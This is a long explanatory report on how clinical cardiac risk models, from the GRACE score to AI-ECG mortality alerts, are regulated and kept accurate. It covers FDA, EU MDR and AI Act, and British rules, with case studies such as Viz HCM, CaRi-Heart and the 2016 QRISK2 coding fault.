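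GRACE's regulatory status is uncertain mainly because some of the decisions it supports are more urgent than others. A six-month mortality estimate that helps a team plan angiography within 72 hours resembles the lung transplant example. An estimate of in-hospital mortality used to select patients for angiography within 24 hours is closer to the FDA's example of predicting death in hospital, even though GRACE uses values from admission rather than a live feed. GRACE's status could therefore depend on the intended use its developer states.

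GRACE shares two inputs with the FDA's heart attack example, but it predicts what will happen to patients whose doctors already suspect a heart attack. CoDE-ACS, which estimates whether a patient is having a heart attack, is much closer to the example and would probably be a device under FDA oversight.

A model like CHARP would also probably qualify for discretion if an American hospital used it, since its two-year horizon leaves plenty of time to review a prediction. The second criterion could be a problem because machine-learning models can use inputs that predict well but have no accepted clinical meaning, such as how often a patient reschedules appointments. The display would also need to show when an important input was missing, as the ejection fraction often was in CHARP's data. If the software postponed appointments by itself, it would replace the cardiologist's judgement, which the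 FDA's reading of the third criterion does not allow.

The Taiwanese mortality alert is the easiest of the three to classify. It analyses an ECG waveform, so it fails the first criterion and cannot qualify for enforcement discretion. Showing the result in a patient list instead of sending an urgent message would not change either conclusion.

### Why enforcement discretion is not an exemption

Software that meets all four criteria is outside the legal definition of a device. The government can bring it back under device law only if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and issues an order after a public comment period. Software under enforcement discretion is still a device, and the FDA can withdraw that discretion by revising its guidance. The FDA issued the January 2026 version without asking for public comment, so it could presumably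 reverse that guidance just as quickly.

An ordinary update can also mean that a product needs FDA authorisation when it didn't before. For example, if a vendor adds a 24-hour prediction to a one-year risk model, the new function needs authorisation. When a vendor says that its product "doesn't need FDA clearance", the hospital should ask whether the product meets the four criteria or falls under enforcement discretion, and get the reasoning in writing.

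FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in announcing the change that it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted by Gonzalez and Newberger). The argument is strongest for simple scores such as GRACE. A doctor may add up the points on paper, so it makes little sense to require a lengthy review before a computer does the same sum.

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their concern is realistic, since hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when it performed poorly in Michigan's test. The danger is greater with machine-learning models, which doctors cannot check by hand. The FDA recommends that developers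 disclose their validation results, but it does not check those results before a product under enforcement discretion goes on sale.

### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the authorised cardiac models described below are in class II, the middle one. Most class II devices reach the market through a *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale. If no comparable device exists, the manufacturer of a low- or moderate-risk device can make a *De Novo* request. When the FDA grants one, it creates a new category with its own requirements, called special controls, and manufacturers of later products can use the first device as the comparison for a 510(k).

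The FDA created one such category in August 2023 for Viz HCM, which analyses ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA formally added the category to its regulations in September 2026, according to Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*. The category covers machine-learning software that flags patients who may have a particular cardiovascular condition and need further tests. A mortality alert might not fit this category, and could need its own De Novo request, because death is not a condition that a doctor can confirm with a test.

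### The evidence behind two authorised models

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* describes a test of the software on past ECGs from 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 2,905 without. Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity 99.1%. Of the 224 flags, 199 (89%) were correct, but this share was high only because the researchers had included so many patients with the disease. At a more realistic prevalence of 2 in 1,000, the FDA gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 13.7%, or about six false alarms for each correct flag. The FDA considered this acceptable because the disease is hard to diagnose and the follow-up tests carry little risk. The true PPV may be somewhat higher, because reviewers could count patients as healthy if their charts did not mention the disease, and some of the false alarms may therefore have been undiagnosed cases.

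Sensitivity ranged from 58% at a hospital in Salem to 74% at one Boston hospital. It was 75% in men and 61% in women. The special controls require test data from at least three "geographically diverse" sites that the developer did not use for training. All three hospitals in this study were in Massachusetts, so authorisation does not replace the need for a local test.

Tempus ECG-AF predicts whether someone aged 65 or over will develop atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, or the related atrial flutter within a year. It received 510(k) clearance in June 2024 under the category created for Viz HCM, according to a copy of FDA data kept by Innolitics, a consultancy. The clearance relied on a retrospective study at three sites, apparently the one that Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues later published as *Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model* (2026).

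| | Developed atrial fibrillation or flutter | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as increased risk | 74 | 317 | 391 |
| Not flagged | 166 | 3,460 | 3,626 |
| Total | 240 | 3,777 | 4,017 |

The sensitivity was 31% and the specificity 92%. About 19% of flagged patients developed the condition, compared with 6% of everyone in the study, so a flag is a reasonable prompt for closer monitoring. Not being flagged is much less informative, because 4.6% of unflagged patients also developed the condition.

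The minimums the researchers had set in advance, 20% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity, were not demanding. In the same patients, a model that only just met both would have had a PPV of about 8%, barely above the 6% expected from flagging people at random. The actual model did much better, but a hospital told that a product "met its prespecified goals" should ask what those goals were.

Neither study tested whether patients did better when doctors saw the results, and the special controls do not require such evidence.

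### Changing a model after authorisation

A manufacturer that retrains an authorised model may need to submit it to the FDA again, unless the FDA has already authorised the change as part of a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve.

FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220063)* partly describes one plan, for software that handles clips of medical images. The manufacturer must keep training and test data separate, and each new version must identify the correct view with a sensitivity and PPV of at least 80%. The plan also requires a minimum share of new test data and limits how often the manufacturer can reuse a test set. Without that limit, the manufacturer could keep adjusting the model until one version passed by luck.

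Not all products have these plans yet. The FDA authorised one in August 2026 when it cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of high blood pressure in the lungs. Tempus ECG-Low EF, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, has none. A hospital should ask whether a product has a plan and how it will hear about new versions, since even a permitted change could alter the number of patients the model flags.

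The plan covers changes by the manufacturer. A hospital that recalibrates an authorised model for its own patients, or moves the threshold beyond what the labelling allows, may be using it in a way the FDA has not reviewed. The hospital should first ask the manufacturer whether the authorisation allows local adjustment.

### Models that a hospital builds for itself

The four criteria concern what software does, regardless of who wrote it. A one-year mortality model that a hospital builds itself can therefore qualify for enforcement discretion, as a vendor's can, and an AI-ECG model that it builds itself still meets the definition of a device.

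The obligations of a hospital whose model is a device are less clear. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. A cardiologist who writes a program for her own clinic fits that description better than a health system that runs a model on every inpatient. The exemption is even less likely to apply if a hospital sells its model or gives it to other hospitals.

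Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to settle how these models are regulated. He argues that models developed and used in academic medical centres should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. There is a good case for a separate framework, because these hospitals can test a model on the patients it will be used for, and having to make a full FDA submission for each model might stop them building any. But a hospital that judges its own model has an interest in approving it. Gottlieb's plan is still a proposal, so a hospital with a model that analyses waveforms or raises urgent alarms should get legal advice before clinicians use it.

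### Discrimination and EHR certification

Some duties apply whether or not a model is a device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 federal rule applied this to decision support tools, from paper scores to AI. From May 2025, it required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

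The rule did not ban such inputs. GRACE uses age, and the machine-learning version adds sex, both for sound medical reasons. But a hospital would need to know that a model uses these inputs and be able to justify them, and an obvious way to do that is to check the model's accuracy separately for each group. A government department can amend the rule without Congress, so hospitals should confirm that its detailed duties are still in force, although the underlying ban on discrimination is in the statute.

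The rules for EHR vendors are changing. Vendors seek federal certification because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, a certified EHR that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

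A new rule, HTI-5, removes these requirements. The government finalised it in October 2026 and published it on 28 October. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). In the proposal, officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The first reason may fairly describe how little clinicians used the information, but much of that information is more useful to the analysts who decide whether to buy a model than to a doctor at the bedside.

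Vendors still have one reason to provide much of this information. To meet the fourth Cures Act criterion, which is also a condition of enforcement discretion, they need to give clinicians enough detail to review a recommendation. The FDA suggests describing the intended patients, the inputs, the data and the validation results. Its list does not cover who funded the model or how the vendor will maintain it, so hospitals that want those details will have to ask for them in the contract.

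## When is a risk model a medical device in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the European Union, almost any software that estimates an individual patient's cardiac risk to inform care is a medical device. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's enforcement discretion, so the harder question is the software's risk class, which determines whether an outside body must assess it. Great Britain still uses older classification rules, which can put the same model in a lower class.

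### How software qualifies as a device

The main EU law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within six months clearly falls within this definition.

Regulators determine a product's intended purpose from its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by writing "for information only" in the manual if its brochure says the product identifies patients who need angiography.

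The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called Snitem after the French trade association that brought the case with Philips France. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem and Philips France argued that such software was a medical device under EU law, so France could not add its own test if the software had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets the EU's requirements.

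The Court agreed, holding that software with a specifically medical purpose is a device even if it never acts directly on the human body, according to Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices*. Garnier explains in *Why the EU Considers Prescription Support Software a Medical Device* that one function with such a purpose is enough, for example using a patient's own data to detect contraindications. But use in a medical setting is not enough by itself, as Mondaq points out, so a program that plans staffing on a cardiac ward is not a device.

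The Court was interpreting an older directive, whose definition of a medical device did not mention prediction or prognosis. The MDR's definition includes both, so the case for treating a risk model as a device is stronger now than it was in 2017.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states' regulators, explains how to apply the definition in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Under the guidance, software is a device if it does more than store, transmit or look up data, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. Software that only reports how many heart failure patients died last year would not qualify, but software that shows a predicted risk beside each patient's name would. MDCG's examples include an app that gives members of the public their ten-year risk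 of cardiovascular disease. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the Court can settle a dispute about what the law means.

In the EU, the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a medical device. A harmless calculator with a medical purpose is still a device, and its low risk can affect only its class. In the United States, by contrast, the time a clinician has to review a prediction can affect whether software is a device.

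An EHR that only replaces paper files is not a device, but a risk model built into it can be. The manufacturer must make clear which modules are devices and whether they have a CE mark. A hospital shouldn't assume that a model is certified because it came with the EHR.

Models based mainly on laboratory tests may instead fall under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has its own classes. MDCG's criterion is whether laboratory data "substantially" drive the intended purpose. GRACE uses creatinine and a cardiac biomarker from the laboratory, but its other six inputs come from elsewhere, so it probably belongs under the MDR. CoDE-ACS interprets a troponin result, so it could well fall under the IVDR.

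### Rule 11, class by class

The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). Rule 11 assigns software to them.

| Class | What the software does |
|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions that may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health |
| IIb | Informs decisions that may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
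| IIa | Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors other bodily processes |
| I | Anything else |

Very little medical software remains in class I, where most stand-alone software was placed under the previous directives. MDCG considers that medical software generally informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and it counts software that estimates the risk of developing a disease as doing so. The law firm Sidley (2019) therefore described class IIa as the default.

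Read literally, Rule 11 would also put much cardiac software in class III, because almost any wrong decision about a heart patient "may" cause death. MDCG narrows this by asking whether a decision based on incorrect output is reasonably likely to cause death. It also provides a table, adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, that combines the patient's situation with how much the decision depends on the software.

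| Patient's situation | Software informs the decision | Software guides the next step | Software diagnoses or triggers treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

"Guides the next step" includes triage and finding early signs of illness. Rule 11 takes precedence over the table, so the classes suggested below are interpretations that a regulator could reject.

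**A two-year outpatient model** such as CHARP would probably be in class IIa. Its patients have serious conditions but are stable enough to attend a clinic, and a cardiologist still decides when they should return. However, a falsely low score could delay a needed visit. If the manufacturer claims the score can safely determine how often patients come, a regulator could reasonably put it in class IIb.

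**GRACE software for planning angiography** is more likely to be in class IIb. Suspected acute coronary syndrome is a critical situation, and the score guides the next step. A falsely high score could also lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure, although it is debatable whether catheter angiography counts as a surgical intervention. Doctors in UKGRIS often seemed to decide on early angiography regardless of the score, but the class depends on intended use, so this wouldn't lower it.

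**An inpatient mortality alert**, such as the Taiwanese AI-ECG model, would be at least class IIb. It identifies patients who may be about to die, and the doctor decides what to do. Class III is possible, particularly if staff are meant to start treatment because of the alert or to rely on its absence. The 2019 version of MDCG's guidance assigned class III to software that analyses images for treatment decisions in acute stroke, and a mortality alert can have equally serious consequences.

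The order of these three models is more certain than their exact classes. A manufacturer has an incentive to describe its software as only informing doctors, even though its sales team has reason to say that it drives decisions. A hospital that sees both descriptions should ask for the intended purpose in the certified documentation and use the product only for that purpose.

### What each class requires

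For every class, the manufacturer must manage risks, keep technical documentation, evaluate the clinical evidence and run a quality system. The classes differ mainly in who checks this work.

| Class | Outside assessment before sale |
|---|---|
| I | Usually none: the manufacturer declares that the device meets the rules |
| IIa | A notified body audits the quality system and checks the documentation for a sample from each category of devices |
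| IIb | As for IIa, but with a sample from each narrower group of similar devices |
| III | A notified body audits the quality system and checks the documentation for every device |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. It charges the manufacturer for the assessment, which can take many months. For a small company with one product, the step from class I to IIa is therefore much bigger than the step from IIa to IIb, because the sample that the notified body assesses will be the company's only device in both IIa and IIb.

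The rules on evidence are also stricter in class III, where manufacturers must normally run a clinical investigation. In lower classes, they can often rely on studies of past patients. A CE mark on a class IIa model means that someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence, but not that the model has passed an impact trial or a test on local data.

Some older software in the EU has not yet been through this process. A manufacturer that declared a product to be in class I under the old directive before 26 May 2021 may be able to keep selling it until the end of 2028, even if Rule 11 now puts the product in a higher class. The manufacturer must have applied to a notified body in time and must not have significantly changed the product's design or purpose. A hospital should ask which law a CE mark refers to, because similar products can have the same mark after very different levels of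 scrutiny.

Under the MDR, a hospital that changes a certified model's intended purpose, or modifies the model in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Recalibrating the model or changing its threshold could trigger these obligations unless the manufacturer's instructions allow for it.

### Models that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts devices that a hospital both makes and uses from most of these requirements. A model can then enter use without a CE mark or a notified body, whatever its class. The hospital must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and several conditions apply:

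- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patients, or can do so well enough.
- It documents the design, the manufacturing process and the performance.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states that it meets the safety requirements, or explains which ones it does not fully meet.
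- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.
- It gives information about the device to the national authority on request.

The exemption matters for CHARP because Amsterdam UMC built the model for its own cardiology clinic. If the hospital had to obtain a class IIa certificate before cardiologists could see the scores, it would have a manufacturer's costs without sales to cover them. Under Article 5(5), it can use much of its existing work. The retrospective test and the silent run supply performance data, and the records of how the model gets its inputs from the EHR form part of the design documentation.

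The Amsterdam hospital may not need the exemption yet. Under the MDR, a device is put into service when the final user has it ready to use for its intended purpose. While only researchers can see CHARP's scores, cardiologists are not using them to plan visits. The hospital should have the paperwork ready before cardiologists can see the scores, even in a small first live study, which may also have to follow the separate rules on clinical investigations.

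The condition about equivalent products is probably the hardest to meet. It isn't enough for the hospital to prefer its own model or find it cheaper. The best evidence would be a direct comparison on local patients, showing that a commercial model ranks their risk less accurately or gives badly calibrated risks. A product can also be unsuitable because it predicts a different outcome. For example, a model of 30-day readmission after discharge would not show which Amsterdam outpatients can safely come less often.

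The same condition can end the exemption later if a company starts selling a model that does the job well enough, because the hospital may no longer be able to justify its own. Article 5(5) sets no deadline for switching, so it makes sense to review the market at fixed intervals and record the result.

The exemption also ends if a hospital transfers the model to another legal entity, even for free. This would happen if Amsterdam gave CHARP to a separate hospital in Utrecht. Utrecht could build its own version from the published method, but would have to meet all the conditions itself. A company that took over CHARP to sell it would be an ordinary manufacturer and need a notified body.

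The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, a term the MDR does not define, and member states may restrict particular types of in-house device. The exemption is therefore useful for one hospital but a poor basis for a regional network. A good in-house model may not spread to neighbouring hospitals, which may buy a worse one instead.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI product is high-risk if certain product laws, including the MDR, cover it and require an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI model in class IIa, IIb or III therefore counts as high-risk, while some in class I may not.

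The Act applies only to AI systems. CHARP and the AI-ECG alert are clearly AI systems because they learned their calculations from data. A program that only adds up fixed GRACE points may well fall outside the Act, although it is still a medical device.

Manufacturers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, risk management, documentation, human oversight, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many of these duties overlap with those in the MDR, and Taylor Wessing advises companies to add them to their existing quality systems. Hospitals that use a high-risk system also have duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it and keeping its logs for at least six months.

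These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product safety laws. The MDR is one of those laws, so the duties apply to medical device software from **2 August 2028**.

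The earlier date, December 2027, could still affect some hospital models, because the list of stand-alone uses includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. Stanford's model for choosing which emergency patients need an ECG within ten minutes looks like such a system. A European hospital that built something similar should take legal advice on whether it has to comply by then.

The status of in-house models is also uncertain. A hospital that relies on Article 5(5) needs no notified body, so its model does not seem to be high-risk on the ground that it is a medical device. If that reading is correct, a hospital could use an in-house mortality alert without the duties of a company selling the same model, even though the alert could be just as dangerous.

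The final law allows the European Commission to switch off particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already has equivalent ones. Until the Commission uses that power, manufacturers will have to comply with both laws from August 2028. Trade associations for device makers had wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the device laws, and the European Parliament proposed moving the MDR to a different part of the Act to achieve this, but the final law did not make that change.

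The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device laws would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. It would also rewrite Rule 11 so that more software falls into the lower classes, and relax some conditions for in-house devices. A model like CHARP might then not need assessment by a notified body, and so might fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

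None of this is law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first agree on a text. After the Omnibus deal of May 2026, Taylor Wessing still described the revision as forthcoming. A manufacturer that delayed certification in the hope of a lower class would take a considerable risk.

### Why Great Britain can put the same model in a lower class

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took effect. Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) kept the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Software that doesn't fit one of the more specific rules is in class I, so the manufacturer itself can declare that the product meets the requirements. The manufacturer must also register the device with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which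 does not assess the device as part of registration.

Northern Ireland follows the MDR under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit arrangement between the UK and the EU. A device there needs a CE mark, and the British equivalent, the UKCA mark, is not enough by itself. The table shows how the three models might be classified in the two systems.

| Model | EU and Northern Ireland | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
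| Two-year outpatient risk | IIa, possibly IIb | I |
| GRACE for planning angiography | IIb | I |
| Inpatient AI-ECG mortality alert | IIb or III | Possibly IIa, otherwise I |

In Great Britain, the alert's class is the least certain. The old rules put a device in class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital bodily processes, and in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. It is unclear whether estimating the risk of death from an ECG counts as either.

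A company could therefore sell an outpatient risk model in Leeds based on its own declaration, but would need a notified body's certificate to sell it in Belfast, even though the software and the patients' risks would be the same. A hospital in Leeds can partly compensate by asking whether the product also has a certificate under the MDR. Many products will have one, because Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements that end in 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law the product meets. The government has proposed accepting them indefinitely.

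British hospitals can also make devices for their own patients. The 2002 regulations mainly concern devices that manufacturers place on the market, and a hospital does not normally do this if it keeps a device within its own legal entity. NHS trusts are separate legal entities, so a trust that passes its model to another trust may lose this protection, much as in the EU.

One part of the British reform took effect in June 2025, giving manufacturers stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report problems. The classification rules have not changed, and many manufacturers can still certify their own software.

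### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on what should replace these rules. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

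The National Commission into the Regulation of AI is particularly concerned about class I, the lowest class of medical device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. It recommends clearer definitions and a new classification system, and thinks some of these products may need more oversight before use. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, adds that the MHRA should consider regulating products by function and should be able to identify which version of an AI device is in use.

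Three of the other proposals would change how a risk model reaches patients:

- **Staged authorisation** would let hospitals use a new model under close supervision before it has full approval. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display.
- **Continuous monitoring** would follow a device's performance throughout its working life, so that regulators would no longer depend on a single assessment before sale.
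- **Stronger powers** for the MHRA would include fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

For risk models, a supervised first stage could produce evidence on how doctors respond to a score. But it would also expose patients to a model with unproven benefit, and it would need a comparison group to show whether patients do better with the model. A fixed end date would help keep the model from becoming standard care before a trial, as happened with the heart-pump calculator.

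More than 12,000 people contributed to the Commission's evidence through surveys, polling, workshops and written submissions. The public broadly supported AI in healthcare, provided it is safe, humans oversee it and patients know when it is being used. In more detailed discussions, 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York gave accuracy the highest priority.

A separate call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Among respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done to monitor products after sale.

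Many respondents were dissatisfied with the rules, but people who answer a call for evidence are likely to have strong views, so the percentages may not represent clinicians or companies in general. They also measure opinions about the rules, not how often self-certified software fails or harms patients. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare noted that governance, oversight or training might deal with some of the concerns better than national regulation.

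The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, but most still have to be turned into rules. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers can change AI devices after approval, a consultation in 2027 on how to define and classify these devices, and a full timetable by spring 2027. On staged authorisation, the government has committed only to "exploring" new pathways.

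The MHRA is testing ideas with real products through its AI Airlock programme. The programme's third phase focuses on monitoring devices after hospitals start using them, and the MHRA planned to select the first developers in November 2026. Until new classification rules take effect, a British hospital that buys a class I risk model must do much of the checking that a notified body would do elsewhere in Europe.

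### CaRi-Heart: on the market with one study

CaRi-Heart, software from the Oxford company Caristo Diagnostics, shows that a CE mark can be weak evidence of benefit. Inflammation in a coronary artery changes the fat around it, and CaRi-Heart measures this change on CT scans. It combines the result with the amount of plaque in the arteries and the patient's other risk factors to estimate the risk of dying from heart disease within eight years.

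CaRi-Heart already had a CE mark when NICE assessed it for possible NHS use in people with suspected coronary artery disease. Researchers working for NICE searched 24 databases up to October 2022 and found only one study of the CaRi-Heart risk score that met their criteria. In the validation group, each one-unit increase in the score was associated with a 4% higher rate of cardiac death (hazard ratio 1.04, 1.03 to 1.06), after adjustment for other risk factors and scan findings. If that ratio holds across the range, a score ten units higher would correspond to a rate about 48% higher.

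This suggests that the score contains useful information, but the reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias and doubted that it applied to the relevant NHS patients. They found no studies of whether using CaRi-Heart changed treatment, improved outcomes or was worth its cost. They also found little evidence on the effects of changing treatment based on a patient's cardiac risk, however that risk was measured. A better score would therefore not have been enough to show that patients benefit.

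NICE did not recommend CaRi-Heart for routine use and asked for more research. This does not contradict the device's CE mark, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and performs as claimed. For a prediction model, an accurate prediction can count as a benefit. NICE has to decide whether using the device would leave NHS patients better off than current care does, and whether the improvement justifies the cost.

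The evidence on prediction has since become much stronger. The ORFAN study (*The Lancet*, 2024) collected data on 40,091 patients who had coronary CT scans at eight UK hospitals, and tested the software on 3,393 of them, who were followed for a median of 7.7 years. Patients in the very high risk group died of cardiac causes at almost seven times the rate of those at low or medium risk (hazard ratio 6.75, 5.17 to 8.82). This comparison leaves out the patients in between, so it makes the score look more decisive than it would be for many individuals. Some of the researchers had financial ties to Caristo.

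ORFAN largely answers the objection that nobody had tested the score on British patients. In related work, doctors at four hospitals saw the results for 744 patients and changed the treatment plan for up to 45% of them, typically by starting or increasing a statin. That is a much larger response than REVEAL-HF found, but there was no control group, so it is unclear how many of these patients' treatment plans would have changed after the scan anyway. It would take a randomised trial lasting several years to show whether these changes help patients live longer.

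## Who is responsible once the model is in use, and how is it kept accurate?

Once a model is in use, the manufacturer is responsible for the product, the hospital for installing it correctly and using it safely, and the clinician for the decision about each patient. A hospital that builds its own model takes on the manufacturer's duties as well.

This division of responsibility leaves gaps. Suppose a hospital laboratory switches to a new troponin test. The manufacturer of the risk model doesn't know about the switch, the cardiologists don't know that it affects the model, and the laboratory may not know that the model exists. Someone at the hospital has to be responsible for recognising that the switch affects the model.

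### DCB0129 and DCB0160

In England, two NHS standards assign that responsibility. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, both date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The manufacturer and the hospital each need:

- a **clinical safety officer**, a registered clinician with training in risk management who approves the safety work
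- a **hazard log**, which lists what could go wrong, how serious and likely it is, and what the organisation has done about it
- a **safety case**, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use

The hazard log has to follow each hazard from its discovery through to monitoring, with dates or version numbers, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. A hospital's entry for a model that predicts mortality in ACS might look like this:

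| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model uses an old creatinine result and shows a risk that is too low |
| Possible harm | Late angiography, leading to a heart attack or death |
| Cause | The laboratory feed stalls |
| Risk before controls | Severity major, likelihood medium |
| Controls | The software withholds the score if the result is more than 24 hours old |
| Evidence | IT staff stopped the feed in a test, and the score disappeared |
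| Risk after controls | Severity major, likelihood very low |
| Owner and next review | Named cardiologist, in six months |

The ratings are judgements, and a log can only include hazards that someone has thought of. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants said the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after a system goes live, and that compliance checks were too weak.

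NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, so they need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply with information standards and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

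### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, mainly to help general practitioners decide who should take a statin. In 2016 the software company TPP found that its record system, SystmOne, had been giving some patients the wrong score. The fault occurred in general practice, but any hospital that connects a model to its EHR could have the same problem.

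ClinRisk developed the QRISK2 formula, and TPP built it into SystmOne. The formula was correct, but Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports two errors in the diagnosis codes that the calculator searched for in a patient's record. Some codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it. TPP then made mistakes when translating the remaining codes from Read 2, the coding system QRISK2 used, to CTV3, which SystmOne used. As a result, the calculator could miss a condition that was in the patient's record.

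NHS England explained in a letter, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, that scores were wrong only when the software filled in the inputs from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the same details got the correct score, as did anyone who used the online calculator. The faulty scores went back to 2009.

TPP reported the fault to the NHS's information centre, and the MHRA heard about it on 26 April, according to Management in Practice. The MHRA wrote to practices on 11 May. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP then disabled the calculator at the MHRA's direction. TPP had corrected it by 9 June.

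TPP estimated that the fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Doctors had to review every affected patient, but TPP expected that most reviews would only require checking the record. The highest priority was patients who were not taking a statin and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. MHRA (2016) described the overall risk to affected patients as low. That is plausible because most scores changed little, but a small error still matters for someone close to a treatment threshold.

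Comparing average predictions with outcomes would probably not have revealed the fault, since some scores were too high and others too low. A more direct check is to enter the same patients' data by hand and compare the two scores. If the fault affected one patient in 100, a random sample of 100 would miss it more than a third of the time. It is better to create a test patient for each diagnosis code and rerun the whole set after every software update.

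### Who is liable for a wrong decision?

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI, so the best guide is a Legal Statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge. The statement does not bind the courts. AI has no legal personality, so a patient can sue only people or organisations.

Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because a model wrongly predicts a low risk, and the patient dies. The court would apply the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Under a later case, *Bolitho*, their opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor who follows a model recommended by NICE would usually pass. That defence is weaker if the patient was outside the model's intended population,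 or if other test results contradicted the prediction.

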